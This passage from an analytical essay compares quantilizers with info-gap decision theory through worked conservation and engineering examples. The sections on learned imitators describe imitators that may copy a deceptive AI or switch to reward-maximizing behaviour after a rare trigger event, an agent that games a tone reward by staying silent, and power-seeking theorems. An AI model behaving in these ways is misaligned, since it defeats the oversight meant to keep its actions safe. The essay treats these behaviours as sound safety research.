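If the true rate is 0.4, every plan saves 20 per cent fewer species than its score, so the plan scored 10 saves 8 and the plan scored 5 saves 4. The error is large, but it doesn't change the ranking. The plan scored 10 is the best at any survival rate above zero. It meets a requirement of 6.5 species as long as the rate is at least 0.325, and every other plan needs a higher rate, so maximizing the score is also the most robust choice in the info-gap sense.

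If a quantilizer's designer described this error only by its average, the base cost would be k = 1.1. The best guarantee would be 5.8, at q = 0.5, and the actual result would be 6.4 species instead of 8. The worst case for the plan scored 10 would be a hidden cost of 11, with none on the other nine plans. The designer would give up 1.6 species to guard against this case, which cannot happen because the animals would have to survive at a rate below zero under that plan.

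The quantilizer's guarantee can't reflect how the errors are connected, because k is a single average and each plan's hidden harm can be anything that fits within it. An info-gap set can be limited to the errors that a single survival rate could produce. A similar restriction helps in Ben-Haim's cantilever example, where the unknown load doesn't depend on the shape the engineer chooses. A straight taper has the lowest stress under the estimated load and is also the most robust shape for any stress limit.

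A lower-scored plan can also be more robust to a shared error. Suppose the plan scored 10 depends entirely on released animals and saves 20s species, where s is the animals' survival rate, while the plan scored 8 saves 6 species by fencing off habitat and 4s through releases. If the agency needs to save 7 species, the first plan fails once s falls below 0.35, and the second only below 0.25. The fencing plan is therefore more robust, but a quantilizer using the original scores still ranks it lower.

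Knowing the source of the error also tells people what to measure. In its simplest form, Ben-Haim and Cogan's spring has one unknown stiffness K, and a known force F moves it by F/K. If the stiffness could exceed its estimate K₀ by up to sh, where s now sets the scale of error, the robustness for a required movement x is

ĥ = (F/x − K₀)/s.

With their figures, F/s = 3 and K₀/s = 1, the predicted movement is 3. A required movement of 1 has a robustness of 2, so the spring could be three times as stiff as estimated and still move that far. An engineer can test the spring to see how close its stiffness comes to that limit. The conservation agency could likewise track some released animals, and one good estimate of survival would correct all ten scores.

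This advantage disappears if the assumed connection is wrong. If the release site in the plan scored 10 has a disease that the other sites don't, survival there could collapse while the other nine predictions remained accurate. The analyst's formula uses a single survival rate, so it would exclude this case, which the quantilizer guards against.

An agency that knows about one error and fears others can use both methods. Suppose it is confident that the survival rate is at least 0.4, and the plan scored 10 again causes suffering, an unlisted harm of 5. If the agency treats both the possible drop in survival and the suffering as hidden cost, k is 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6, and the best guarantee is 4.83, at q = 0.6. It can instead recalculate the scores for a survival rate of 0.4, which makes them run from 0.8 to 8, and use the quantilizer to guard only against the suffering. Then k is 0.5 and the best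 guarantee rises to 5.55, at q = 0.4. This higher guarantee requires the agency to be right about both the lowest survival rate and the average suffering.

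## Whether the base distribution can be trusted

An agency that uses a quantilizer has to be right about both γ and the average hidden cost under γ. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it warned that the results depend strongly on how the designer specifies γ. The proof takes γ and the base cost k as given, so the agency needs separate evidence for both.

### What past decisions reveal about k

Suppose the agency examines 1,000 past decisions drawn from γ and finds no hidden cost in any of them. It can then be 95 per cent confident that hidden costs arise in at most about 0.3 per cent of such decisions. If that bound holds, a 0.1-quantilizer would make a decision with a hidden cost at most about 3 per cent of the time.

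This limits how often hidden costs arise, but not how large they are. If one decision in 10,000 has a hidden cost of 5,000, that decision alone makes k equal to 0.5, and a sample of 1,000 would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A reader commenting on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from AI models that imitate people, remarks that the guarantee relies on each action's hidden cost having an upper limit. Strictly, only the average needs a limit, but the reader is right in practice because no finite record can limit the average if a single unseen action could cost any amount. If the agency knows that no action has a hidden cost above 100, the clean record supports a k of about 0.3.

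### Averages that let benefits cancel harms

The agency also has to decide what to average. In the earlier example of unlisted benefits, nine plans each had a benefit of 1 that the score left out, and the plan scored 10 had a harm of 9. The same facts give three different averages under γ, and the 0.3-quantilizer's guarantee depends on which one the agency knows:

| What the agency knows | Average under γ | Guaranteed value at q = 0.3 |
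|---|---|---|
| Net shortfall only | 0 | none |
| Net shortfall, and that no benefit exceeds 1 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Hidden cost | 0.9 | 6.00 |
| Absolute error | 1.8 | 3.00 |

Harms and benefits cancel only in the net shortfall. The absolute error, which Taylor used in her 2016 formulation, counts benefits as errors too.

The net shortfall is the easiest to measure because the agency only has to compare total results with total scores. To measure hidden cost, it has to assess decisions one by one. Random mistakes in those assessments raise the estimated hidden cost on average, which makes the estimate more conservative.

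### Carey's three cases

Carey's results for the net shortfall depend on whether hidden harms or hidden benefits have a limit.

If no hidden benefit exceeds b, quantilization gives the best guarantee, however large the harms are. Adding b to every score keeps the ranking the same and ensures that no score understates an action's value, so the original proof applies with a base cost of k + b. For the ten actions with k = 0.5 and b = 1, the best guarantee is 6, at q = 0.5, compared with 7.33 when there are no hidden benefits. Once b reaches 4, no quantilizer guarantees more than imitation, which guarantees 5.

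If no harm exceeds c but benefits have no limit, imitation still guarantees 5, and the top action guarantees 10 − c. The 0.3-quantilizer guarantees only 9 − c, because benefits from the actions it leaves out could offset the maximum harm on all three actions it draws from. With c = 6, a benefit of about 1.86 on each of the other seven actions would be enough. The 0.3-quantilizer would then get 3, compared with 4 for the top action and 5 for imitation.

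Carey's proof for this case shows that no rule can beat the larger of the two guarantees, because a rule's worst case is a weighted average of two values, neither of which exceeds the corresponding guarantee. His theorem, read literally, limits every rule to the smaller guarantee. That can't be right, since with c = 2 the top action guarantees 8, while imitation guarantees 5.

If harms and benefits are both unlimited, even a small departure from γ loses the guarantee that imitation has. A 0.9-quantilizer leaves out the action scored 1 and draws evenly from the other nine. Suppose that action has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the action scored 10 has a hidden harm of 1,000. The net shortfall under γ is zero, but the 0.9-quantilizer's average true value is about −105. A quantilizer may still do well without a guarantee. In Carey's experiments, quantilizers improved on imitation most clearly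 in a task of this kind.

### Butterfly effects

Taylor worried that this last case might be the normal one, because ordinary actions can have "butterfly effects". A wildlife manager who sets traps on Tuesday instead of Monday changes the traffic on a country road and perhaps who has an accident there. Over decades, such small differences could matter far more than anything the score measures.

Suppose each action has a remote effect of either +1,000 or −1,000, equally often under γ. Counting only the harmful effects, the average hidden cost is about 500, so a 0.3-quantilizer's guarantee is worse than −1,600. The net shortfall is zero because gains and losses cancel, but if the effects have no known limit, a zero net shortfall supports a guarantee only for imitating γ.

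A designer can reply that remote effects are probably unrelated to the score. If they average zero among high-scoring actions as well as low-scoring ones, they also average zero for the quantilizer. This lack of a relationship is plausible for traffic accidents, but less plausible when the score penalizes the source of a remote benefit. For example, slow plans may score badly but give the public time to object to a serious mistake, and a quantilizer that drops them would lose this protection.

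The designer could also define V narrowly, for example by counting only effects on animals in the region over the next ten years. That makes k easier to estimate, but the guarantee no longer covers remote effects.

### Drawing from the wrong distribution

Even if k is right for the trusted γ, the quantilizer may draw from a different distribution, γ′, because the designer has only an estimate of what trusted people do. Suppose γ′ gives every action at most R times its trusted probability. A quantilizer that uses γ′ then satisfies

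Q(a) ≤ γ′(a)/q ≤ R × γ(a)/q,

so its expected hidden cost is at most Rk/q. With q = 0.3 and k = 0.5, the limit is 1.67 if R = 1 and 3.33 if R = 2.

The cost can reach this limit. Suppose γ′ gives the action scored 10 a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1 and leaves out the action scored 1. The 0.3-quantilizer now takes the action scored 10 with probability 2/3 and the action scored 9 with probability 1/3. If the action scored 10 has a hidden cost of 5, the expected hidden cost is 3.33 and the average true value is 6.33, one point below the guarantee the designer expected.

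The limit weakens only if γ′ overestimates an action's trusted probability. If γ′ underestimates it, the quantilizer may miss a good plan, but that error doesn't allow extra harm.

If γ′ includes an action that γ never takes, no value of R is large enough, and the expected cost has no upper limit. The designer can still limit how often the quantilizer takes such actions. If their total probability under γ′ is 0.001, a 0.3-quantilizer takes one at most 0.33 per cent of the time, but a 0.001-quantilizer could take one every time if they all score highest. There is about a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 draws from γ′ would include none of these actions, so the designer could easily miss the problem.

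### Human choices and uniform sampling

The obvious source for γ is what people do, but one person in a given situation may have only one likely choice. A perfect predictor would give that choice a probability close to 1, and the quantilizer would have almost nothing to rank. A designer could get more variety by asking what the person would have done if the options had come in a different order, or if another idea had come to mind first. These changes must not affect which choice is wise. Changing the weather, for example, could affect whether someone should take a coat. Pooling many people's choices also adds variety, but then k has to cover the careless people as well as the careful ones.

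Sampling evenly from all the options avoids the need for human data, and in some settings it is defensible. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states of its environment. The agent chooses evenly among the states with an observed reward of at least δ. If there are n such states and at most m are corrupt, its long-run average true reward is at least

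(1 − m/n) × δ.

If 1,000 states are above a threshold of 0.8 and at most 50 of them are corrupt, the guarantee is 0.76. If the agent raises the threshold to 0.95 and only 100 states remain, all 50 corrupt states could be among them, and the guarantee falls to 0.475. The designer trusts an upper limit on the number of corrupt states, which might be reasonable for a machine with a few bad sensors.

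A uniform distribution over plans or their outcomes is much harder to defend. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that many ways of making decisions, including quantilization with a uniform γ, favour keeping options open. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if he goes left, but if he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple.

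There are six ways to assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. With q = 1/3, a quantilizer takes the highest-scoring outcome, which means survival in four of the six cases. With q = 2/3, it draws evenly from the top two outcomes. It then always survives in two cases and survives half the time in the other four, so death is never more likely than survival. In general, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many score assignments favour the larger set as the smaller one. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a post announcing the paper, explains that the result depends on how easily a change of goal redirects the decision maker, not on whether it optimizes.

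In this example, the bias comes from γ. Drawing uniformly from the three outcomes avoids the ghost two-thirds of the time, even before any ranking. If most possible outcomes involve an AI system that keeps running and controlling resources, a uniform γ gives those outcomes most of the probability. Capping their probability at 1/q times its value under γ then offers no protection.

Pac-Man's survival is harmless, and the theorem doesn't show that keeping options open leads to harm. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of the scores equally, although designers don't assign scores at random. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what such theorems, including theirs, imply about existential risk from AI.

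The result for quantilizers also assumes a uniform γ, so it is an objection only to that choice of γ. If γ reflects human choices, and people very rarely seize control of resources, a quantilizer with a moderate q will rarely choose such plans either, because it can make them at most 1/q times as likely as they are under γ.

### How many bits of search q allows

Another objection is that a quantilizer with a small q is effectively an optimizer with a limited number of bits to describe its choice. Suppose random draws from γ are numbered in a long list. About a fraction q of them will score in the top fraction q of γ, so the first few multiples of 1/q draws will almost certainly include one. An optimizer can specify that draw by its number, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits plus a few more. An optimizer limited to that many bits therefore scores about as well as the quantilizer. The value of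 log₂(1/q) is about 7 bits when q is 0.01 and about 20 when q is one millionth.

A base distribution γ that favours short descriptions can also make a quantilizer dangerous. Suppose each extra bit in a plan's description halves its probability. The best plan with a 20-bit description then has a probability of roughly one in a million, and a quantilizer with q no larger than that scores at least as well as this plan. If the plan is to run a short program that builds an unrestricted maximizer, a 20-bit plan may be enough to cause a disaster.

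However, equal scores don't imply equal hidden costs. A commenter on *Explained simply*, a short introduction to quantilizers, suggests a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to sample N actions from the base distribution γ and take the best. An action a can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so its probability of being chosen is at most N × γ(a). The expected hidden cost is then at most N times that of a single draw from γ, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. This search also uses about log₂N bits, but it uses them to choose among plans from γ, and an optimizer that uses as many bits to choose among all short programs has no such limit.

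So the reply works if γ comes from human choices and people would almost never run the dangerous program. It fails if γ gives every short program a substantial probability, as an AI model that has learned to imitate people may.

### Learned imitators

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a designer who trains a generative model on human text, asks it how a good person would accomplish a task, samples many answers and keeps one of the best. The model may describe the plan of someone who only thinks they are good. Asking for an unusually capable person improves the plans but also makes their mistakes more dangerous. With a very small q, the quantilizer might even select a plan from a deceptive AI system that the model is imitating. The post concludes that quantilizing increases a model's risk about as much as its power, and that log₂(1/q) bits is a small gain for about 1/q samples.

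A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people, not safer than the imitator. They are useful when the training data are safe and the task doesn't require a very small q. The commenter worries more that the data may be unsafe. The defence is fair, but an imitator trained on safe data can still be unsafe.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They study an ideal learner that considers every computable hypothesis about how trusted people behave and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Suppose one hypothesis describes these people correctly, and a second makes the same predictions until some simple event first happens, then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. Past behaviour can't count against the second hypothesis, because the event hasn't happened yet.

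If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, the learner gives it about a millionth as much weight as the first. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of roughly one in a million, even if the people would never behave that way. The bit-limit objection requires this situation. A quantilizer choosing among whole courses of action with q set to one millionth could always maximize the proxy. With q = 0.1, this hypothesis would lead it to do so about one time in 100,000, but that figure does not limit the expected harm, because the trusted probability of that behaviour is zero.

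More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

Ordinary measures of accuracy also fail to detect this problem. Developers usually train an imitator to give high probability to what people did. An imitator might follow people perfectly 99.9 per cent of the time and otherwise do things they would never do. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the people to the imitator would then be only about 0.001, but the divergence in the other direction would be infinite. A system can therefore stay close to an imitator that seems close to the trusted people and still do things they would never do.

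The theorem concerns systems that maximize reward under a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator. The common version penalizes the divergence instead of limiting it. The system then multiplies each action's probability under the imitator by an exponential function of its reward, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, and rescales the results to add up to one. With a penalty weight of 1, an action with a base probability of one in a million becomes more likely than not once its reward is 14 points above all the others. A 0.1-quantilizer would take it at most one time in 100,000, however high its reward. Quantilizers therefore amplify an imitator's small errors less than these systems do, as long as q isn't tiny.

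Cohen and colleagues also tested a language model, Mixtral, as the imitator. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies, which Mixtral wrote, had a positive tone. They limited the agent's divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget to start this pattern, but staying silent after that used little. With a budget of 10, it managed this only some of the time. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the agent's 85 per cent of the time with the budget of 10 and 89 per cent with the budget of 20.

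A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to making something 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who is trying to be polite. They conclude that the agent probably differed more from real teachers than from the model of them.

The experiment used neither an ideal learner nor a quantilizer, and the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The divergence budgets were also large for a quantilizer. A q-quantilizer's divergence from its base distribution is at most ln(1/q), which is only 4.6 nats for q = 0.01, so the result is better evidence against very small values of q than against moderate ones.

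The imitator still needs to be checked when q = 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) considers costs that are always zero when the expert acts, and derives lower bounds on the cost an imitator may incur. An estimate of k from the expert's record may therefore be too low for a system that copies the expert.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that never overestimates how likely trusted people are to take an action. It keeps a set of plausible models of these people and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

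Suppose one plausible model predicts that wildlife managers would drop poison from aircraft 2 per cent of the time, and another predicts that they never would. An imitator that averages the two gives the plan a probability of 1 per cent. If the plan scores highest, a 0.01-quantilizer using that average would choose it every time. The cautious imitator gives the plan a probability of zero, so a quantilizer using it would never choose the plan.

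If the true model is in the set, the cautious imitator gives no action more probability than the trusted people do. Cohen and colleagues use this fact to show that a limit on divergence from the cautious imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the trusted people. It also keeps a quantilizer's expected hidden cost within k/q, because R is then at most 1. The quantilizer must not scale the probabilities up to make them sum to 1. If they sum to less than q, it has to ask for help some of the time.

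The true model stays in the set with high probability if the imitator considers it from the start and discards unlikely models slowly enough. But nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Developers could compare several trained models instead, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

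People also have to be available to answer requests for help. These requests become rare over time, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over unlimited time. The total number of requests can still grow without limit, as it would if the probability of asking fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions.

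## Whether robustness near an estimate says anything about large errors

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the quality of its base distribution, and an info-gap guarantee similarly depends on the estimate m₀ at the centre of its error sets. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory in Australia since the end of 2006. He mainly objects that Ben-Haim offers the theory for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little better than a guess, yet ranks actions by what happens close to that estimate.

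### A safe neighbourhood and what lies beyond it

Suppose an engineer must choose a mount for a machine that will vibrate at an unknown frequency. The best estimate is 20 hertz, but the true frequency could be anything from 10 to 30. Mount A contains a damper tuned to 20 hertz and works only from 18 to 22 hertz. Mount B is a stiff frame that works at every frequency except between 21 and 21.1 hertz, where it resonates.

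If the engineer measures error in hertz, mount A has a robustness of 2 hertz. Mount B has a robustness of 1 hertz, because an error slightly larger than that could put the machine in the resonant band. Mount A therefore ranks higher under info-gap analysis, even though it fails over 16 of the 20 hertz in the range and mount B fails over a tenth of one hertz.

Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, observes that it is easy to construct decisions like mount A, which are robust near the estimate and fragile elsewhere. Info-gap analysis does not detect this fragility because the analyst widens the error set only until it contains one failure. Two actions that first fail at the same distance from the estimate therefore have the same robustness, however they perform under larger errors.

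Sniedovich also argues that the measure is an old one, the radius of stability. This is the radius of the largest ball around a nominal parameter value within which a system is stable at every value. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* proves the point by replacing "stable" with "meets the requirement", which turns the radius into ĥ. The astronomer von Hoerner used the term in 1957 for a limit beyond which external forces sweep stars away, and control engineers use it for the largest disturbance a design can withstand. In another review, Sniedovich (2022) quotes other specialists in deep uncertainty who describe info-gap theory as a resurgence of the same idea under a new label.

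He accepts the radius as a measure of robustness to small disturbances around a well-chosen value, but objects to using it where the nominal value may be badly wrong and nothing makes nearby values more likely than distant ones.

The example of the two mounts supports him. If errors around the 20-hertz estimate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 hertz, mount A fails about once in 16,000 installations and mount B about once in 113, so info-gap analysis is right to recommend A. With a standard deviation of 2 hertz, mount A fails 32 per cent of the time and mount B less than 2 per cent. The two are equally likely to fail when the standard deviation is about 0.87 hertz. In this example, info-gap analysis recommends the more reliable mount only when the estimate is good, and Ben-Haim says that nobody needs the method in that case.

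Sniedovich would have the engineer examine the whole range of possible frequencies, or a sample that represents it. This test clearly favours mount B, but in closer cases the result would depend on how the engineer spread the sample. Giving every hertz the same weight comes close to assuming a uniform distribution, which Ben-Haim refuses to do, and a range without limits has no obvious representative sample.

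### What Ben-Haim says about locality

Ben-Haim argues that the analysis is not local, because the family of error sets usually expands without limit. He accepts that a different best guess will usually lead to a different decision, but says the analyst never assumes the guess is correct.

This defence of the guarantee is sound. Mount A does work for every error up to 2 hertz, however the engineer arrived at the estimate of 20. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* contains a diagram in which a rumour goes into the robustness model and a robust decision comes out. The diagram is unfair as a criticism of the guarantee, which is conditional and remains true even when the estimate is a rumour. But the objection does apply to the ranking, because the engineer never consults the larger sets in the model once mount A has failed.

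The ranking also depends heavily on the initial estimate. If the engineer had estimated 25 hertz instead of 20, mount A would have had no robustness and mount B a robustness of 3.9. Mount A ranks higher only for estimates between 19.5 and 21.55 hertz. An engineer who repeated the analysis with several plausible estimates would notice this, but the theory has no rule for choosing among the different answers.

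The whole robustness curve sometimes helps, because lowering the requirement extends the analysis to larger errors. Suppose the engineer scores performance from 0 to 10 and requires at least 5. Mount A scores 0 outside its working range, while mount B still scores 4 when it resonates. If the engineer could accept a score of 4, mount B would have unlimited robustness, and mount A would still have a robustness of 2. The engineer can therefore learn from the curve that a failure near the estimate is mild, but not that it is rare. If mount B scored 0 at resonance, its curve would be the same whether the resonant band were a tenth of a hertz wide or stretched to 30 hertz.

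The ecologist Mark Burgman, a co-author of both the rhino study and the reserve-planning study, defended local analysis in 2008. He argued that somebody eventually has to buy the reserve or build the fence, and people then want to know how far the facts can depart from the model behind that decision. Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, answers that he knows of no published application in conservation with this modest aim. He says the published studies use info-gap theory to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, and quotes Burgman's papers as evidence.

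Part of this dispute is about what "severe" uncertainty means. Drawing on Ben-Haim's writing, Sniedovich takes it to mean that the estimate is likely to be substantially wrong. Moilanen and colleagues say only that planners have no meaningful estimate of the size of the error. A planner can have a fairly good estimate without knowing how good it is, and a local analysis is much easier to defend in that case than when the estimate is a guess.

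### Two different maximin problems

Sniedovich and Ben-Haim also disagree about whether info-gap robustness is a form of maximin, largely because they mean different maximin problems. Ben-Haim compares his method with a decision maker who fixes a horizon h and takes the action with the best worst outcome in N(h). In Sniedovich's version, the decision maker chooses both an action and a horizon, and an opponent then chooses any m in N(h). The payoff is h if the action still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. If the action can fail within the chosen horizon, the opponent can make the payoff zero. The best payoff that action a can guarantee is therefore ĥ(a, r_c), and the maximin choice is the most robust action.

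This construction is correct, and Ben-Haim accepts that an analyst can often compute robustness with algorithms written for maximin. The construction makes it hard to defend his 2006 description of info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". It also means that info-gap analysis, like maximin, depends only on the worst case in a set.

Ben-Haim still replies that a match an observer can find afterwards doesn't help the person who has to decide. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, he asks whether the decision maker trusts the figure for the limit of what is possible more than the figure for the result that is needed.

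A planner who trusts the performance requirement more than the horizon of uncertainty has good reason to prefer robust satisficing to maximin with a fixed horizon. That reason doesn't address locality, because the engineer could know the required performance exactly and still have a bad estimate of the frequency.

### When greater robustness means a greater chance of success

Ben-Haim's proxy theorems better answer the objection that robustness is only local, because under their conditions the more robust action is also at least as likely to succeed. He says that this is not true in general. An action succeeds throughout the error set at its own robustness, but each of two actions can also succeed at values where the other fails. The less robust action may then be more likely to succeed, as mount B is when the errors are large.

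The most useful of the theorems has two main conditions:

- The outcome depends on one uncertain number, and moving that number in a given direction never helps an action at one point and hurts it at another.
- Neither the error sets nor the true probability distribution of that number depends on which action the decision maker takes.

Ben-Haim adds technical conditions, such as that the sets grow without jumps and that both actions have a positive, finite robustness.

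One of his examples is an animal with an hour left to feed before night. Its current site yields energy at a known rate of 1 unit an hour. Another site should yield 1.1, but that estimate is rough. If the estimate is right, the animal gets 1.09 units by moving after a tenth of the hour and 1.06 by moving after four-tenths. Suppose it needs 0.9 units to survive. The early move succeeds if the new site yields at least 0.89 units an hour, and the later move succeeds if it yields at least 0.83.

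The later move therefore succeeds in every case where the early one does, and in some others. It has the greater robustness, 2.67 against 2.11 on Ben-Haim's scale, and it is at least as likely to keep the animal alive under any probability distribution for the new site. That includes distributions in which the true yield is nowhere near 1.1. When large errors can only make matters worse in the same direction as small ones, an analysis that starts from a poor estimate still ranks the actions correctly. (An animal that needed only 0.9 units could make sure of them by never leaving the first site, so it would not need the theorem.)

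The mounts fail the condition about direction. As the frequency rises from 20 hertz, mount B works, then fails, then works again.

Ben-Haim argues that the restriction to a single number is less limiting than it seems, because an analyst can combine many uncertainties into one. For example, an investor may not know the returns on twenty assets, but more money next year is always better than less, so the analyst can treat next year's money as the single uncertain number. But the distribution of that number then depends on which assets the investor buys, which violates the condition on probabilities.

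For such cases Ben-Haim has a more general theorem, which requires the error sets and the true probabilities to be "coherent". They are coherent when the action more likely to meet the requirement also has more room between the critical value of the uncertain number and the worst value in its error set, measured at the horizons where each action first reaches its limit. Given the theorem's other assumptions, an action has more room exactly when it is more robust. So coherence amounts to robustness and probability favouring the same action, which is also the theorem's conclusion.

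The theorem is valid, but a planner can't check coherence directly without knowing which action is more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim suggests that competition selects for coherence, since animals and firms whose error sets happen to be coherent will survive more often. That could explain why robust satisficing is common among foragers, but it is little help to a government that will build only one dam.

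A third theorem, more useful to the planner, covers cases like the earlier one of actions A and B, whose errors had the same distribution once the analyst divided them by the right scale. For normally distributed quantities, the analyst would subtract each action's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The analyst doesn't need to know the family of distributions, but must have the correct centre and scale for each action.

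If the error sets are scaled wrongly, robustness can rank options in the opposite order to their probability of success. Suppose a delay is exponentially distributed, averaging one day with the first supplier and half a day with the second, and the buyer can tolerate one day. The second supplier then delivers in time 86 per cent of the time and the first 63 per cent. If the buyer has heard that the second supplier is less predictable, and so uses error sets from 0 to h days for the first and from 0 to 2h days for the second, the first has a robustness of 1 and the second only 0.5. This is a simple case of an example Ben-Haim gives to show how incoherent sets arise.

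### How the choice of scale decides the ranking

In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, published in *Methods in Ecology and Evolution*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) assessed about eight years of ecologists' applications of info-gap theory. They named four concerns: sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis, "arbitrary error model parameterisation", and the ad hoc use of notions of plausibility. They accepted Sniedovich's argument that the method gives no protection against severe uncertainty. They advised ecologists not to use it by default, and said that anyone who does use it should explain why it would be informative in the case at hand.

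Their concern about the error model includes the numbers used to compare errors in different quantities. These numbers are easy to overlook because an analyst who lets every estimate vary by the same fraction may think this treats them all alike.

Consider two plans for saving a colony of seabirds. One works if at least 80 per cent of adults survive the year, and the estimate is 90 per cent. The other works if at least 40 per cent of chicks survive, and the estimate is 50 per cent. The analyst can write the same estimates as survival rates or as death rates, and can measure errors as fractions or in percentage points:

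| How the analyst measures error | Robustness of the adult plan | Robustness of the chick plan |
|---|---|---|
| As a fraction of the survival rate | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| As a fraction of the death rate | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| In percentage points | 10 | 10 |

The chick plan wins in the first row, the adult plan wins in the second, and the plans tie in the third, though the birds are the same in all three. The adult death rate has to double from 10 to 20 per cent before the adult plan fails. That sounds very safe, but it means the survival rate falls by only a ninth, from 90 to 80 per cent.

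Rescaling a single quantity has the same effect. If the analyst measures in percentage points but lets chick survival vary twice as much as adult survival at each horizon, the robustness of the chick plan falls from 10 to 5 and the adult plan becomes the more robust one. If adult survival varies twice as much as chick survival, the chick plan is more robust.

This doesn't affect the ranking when every action depends on the same uncertain number in the way the proxy theorem requires. In one of Ben-Haim's examples, a central bank wants to keep inflation below a ceiling but is unsure how the public forms its expectations. He divides the error in each of two coefficients by a rough guess at its likely size. Changing those guesses would change every robustness value but not the order of the interest rates, because public expectations add the same unknown amount to inflation whatever rate the bank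 sets. The ranking of the seabird plans could change, since each plan relies on a different unknown.

Field data can supply a scale. If the standard error is 2 percentage points for adult survival and 10 for chick survival, the adult plan can tolerate an error of five standard errors and the chick plan only one. If both errors are also normally distributed around the estimates, the third proxy theorem applies and the adult plan is more likely to work.

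But using standard errors brings probability back into the analysis, as it did in the reserve study, and Hayes and colleagues object to something close to this. They consider talk of plausible errors incompatible with the theory's premise that nobody knows which errors are likely, and they doubt that conclusions reached this way would survive scrutiny. Their objection is strong when analysts claim to need no such knowledge and then call a robustness of 0.5 reassuring, but weaker when they state their standard errors and accept that the result depends on them.

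### Limiting the shortfall at every distance

Info-gap robustness also leaves the decision maker with no promise at all for errors larger than ĥ. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, which the journal *Operations Research* published in 2023, keep the idea of a target but replace the safe neighbourhood with a limit on how fast the outcome may deteriorate. For an uncertain m with estimate m₀, their condition is

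r_c − R(a, m) ≤ κ × (distance from m₀ to m), for every possible m.

The smallest κ that satisfies this is the fragility that Saday and colleagues later used, and the decision maker chooses the least fragile action.

In the full model, the unknown is a probability distribution. The estimate gives each historical observation equal probability, so a firm with a year of weekly data would give each of its 52 observations a probability of 1/52. Long and colleagues mostly measure distance with the Wasserstein metric, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The decision maker might accept an expected cost 5 per cent above the lowest achievable on the historical data. Solving the model then gives the least fragile decision that meets this target on those data.

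Robust optimization, by contrast, needs the size of the set of distributions in advance. A theoretical formula gives a size large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but its constants are hard to estimate. Analysts therefore usually choose the size by testing candidate values on held-out data, which is difficult with only 52 observations.

The earlier comparison of two actions shows how the promise changes. At an error of size h, action A has a worst score of 10 − 5h and action B has a worst score of 8 − h. Suppose the requirement is 7.8:

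| Size of error | Worst score of A | Worst score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.44 | 7.8 | 7.56 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

Info-gap analysis ranks A above B because A's robustness is 0.44 and B's is 0.2. The model of Long and colleagues ranks B above A because covering errors of every size takes a κ of 5 for A and only 1 for B. B may fall slightly short of the requirement even when the estimate is nearly right, but its shortfall can never exceed one point per unit of error. The model ranks A first only when the requirement exceeds 8, because B would then fall short even with no error.

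As in the earlier comparison with maximin, B's gentle decline is the better promise only if a near miss does little harm.

The new condition covers large errors explicitly, but it doesn't fully resolve the problem in Sniedovich's example. Suppose again that the engineer requires a score of 5 and that both mounts score 0 when they fail. Mount A falls short by 5 points just beyond a distance of 2, so it needs a κ of 2.5. Mount B falls short by the same amount just beyond a distance of 1, so it needs a κ of 5. The engineer would still choose mount A. If mount B scored 4 at resonance, its κ would be 1 and the engineer would choose it, without having to lower the requirement first. So κ is larger when a failure is worse, but it is also still larger when the failure lies closer to the estimate, and it still doesn't depend on how narrow the failing band is.

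The guarantee also weakens with distance, since a κ of 5 permits a shortfall of 50 points at a distance of 10. If losses grow with the square of the error and errors have no limit, no finite κ can satisfy the condition. Long and colleagues generally assume that the uncertain quantities are bounded, which avoids this problem. Because the condition uses a distance, the seabird planner would still have to decide how to compare adults with chicks.

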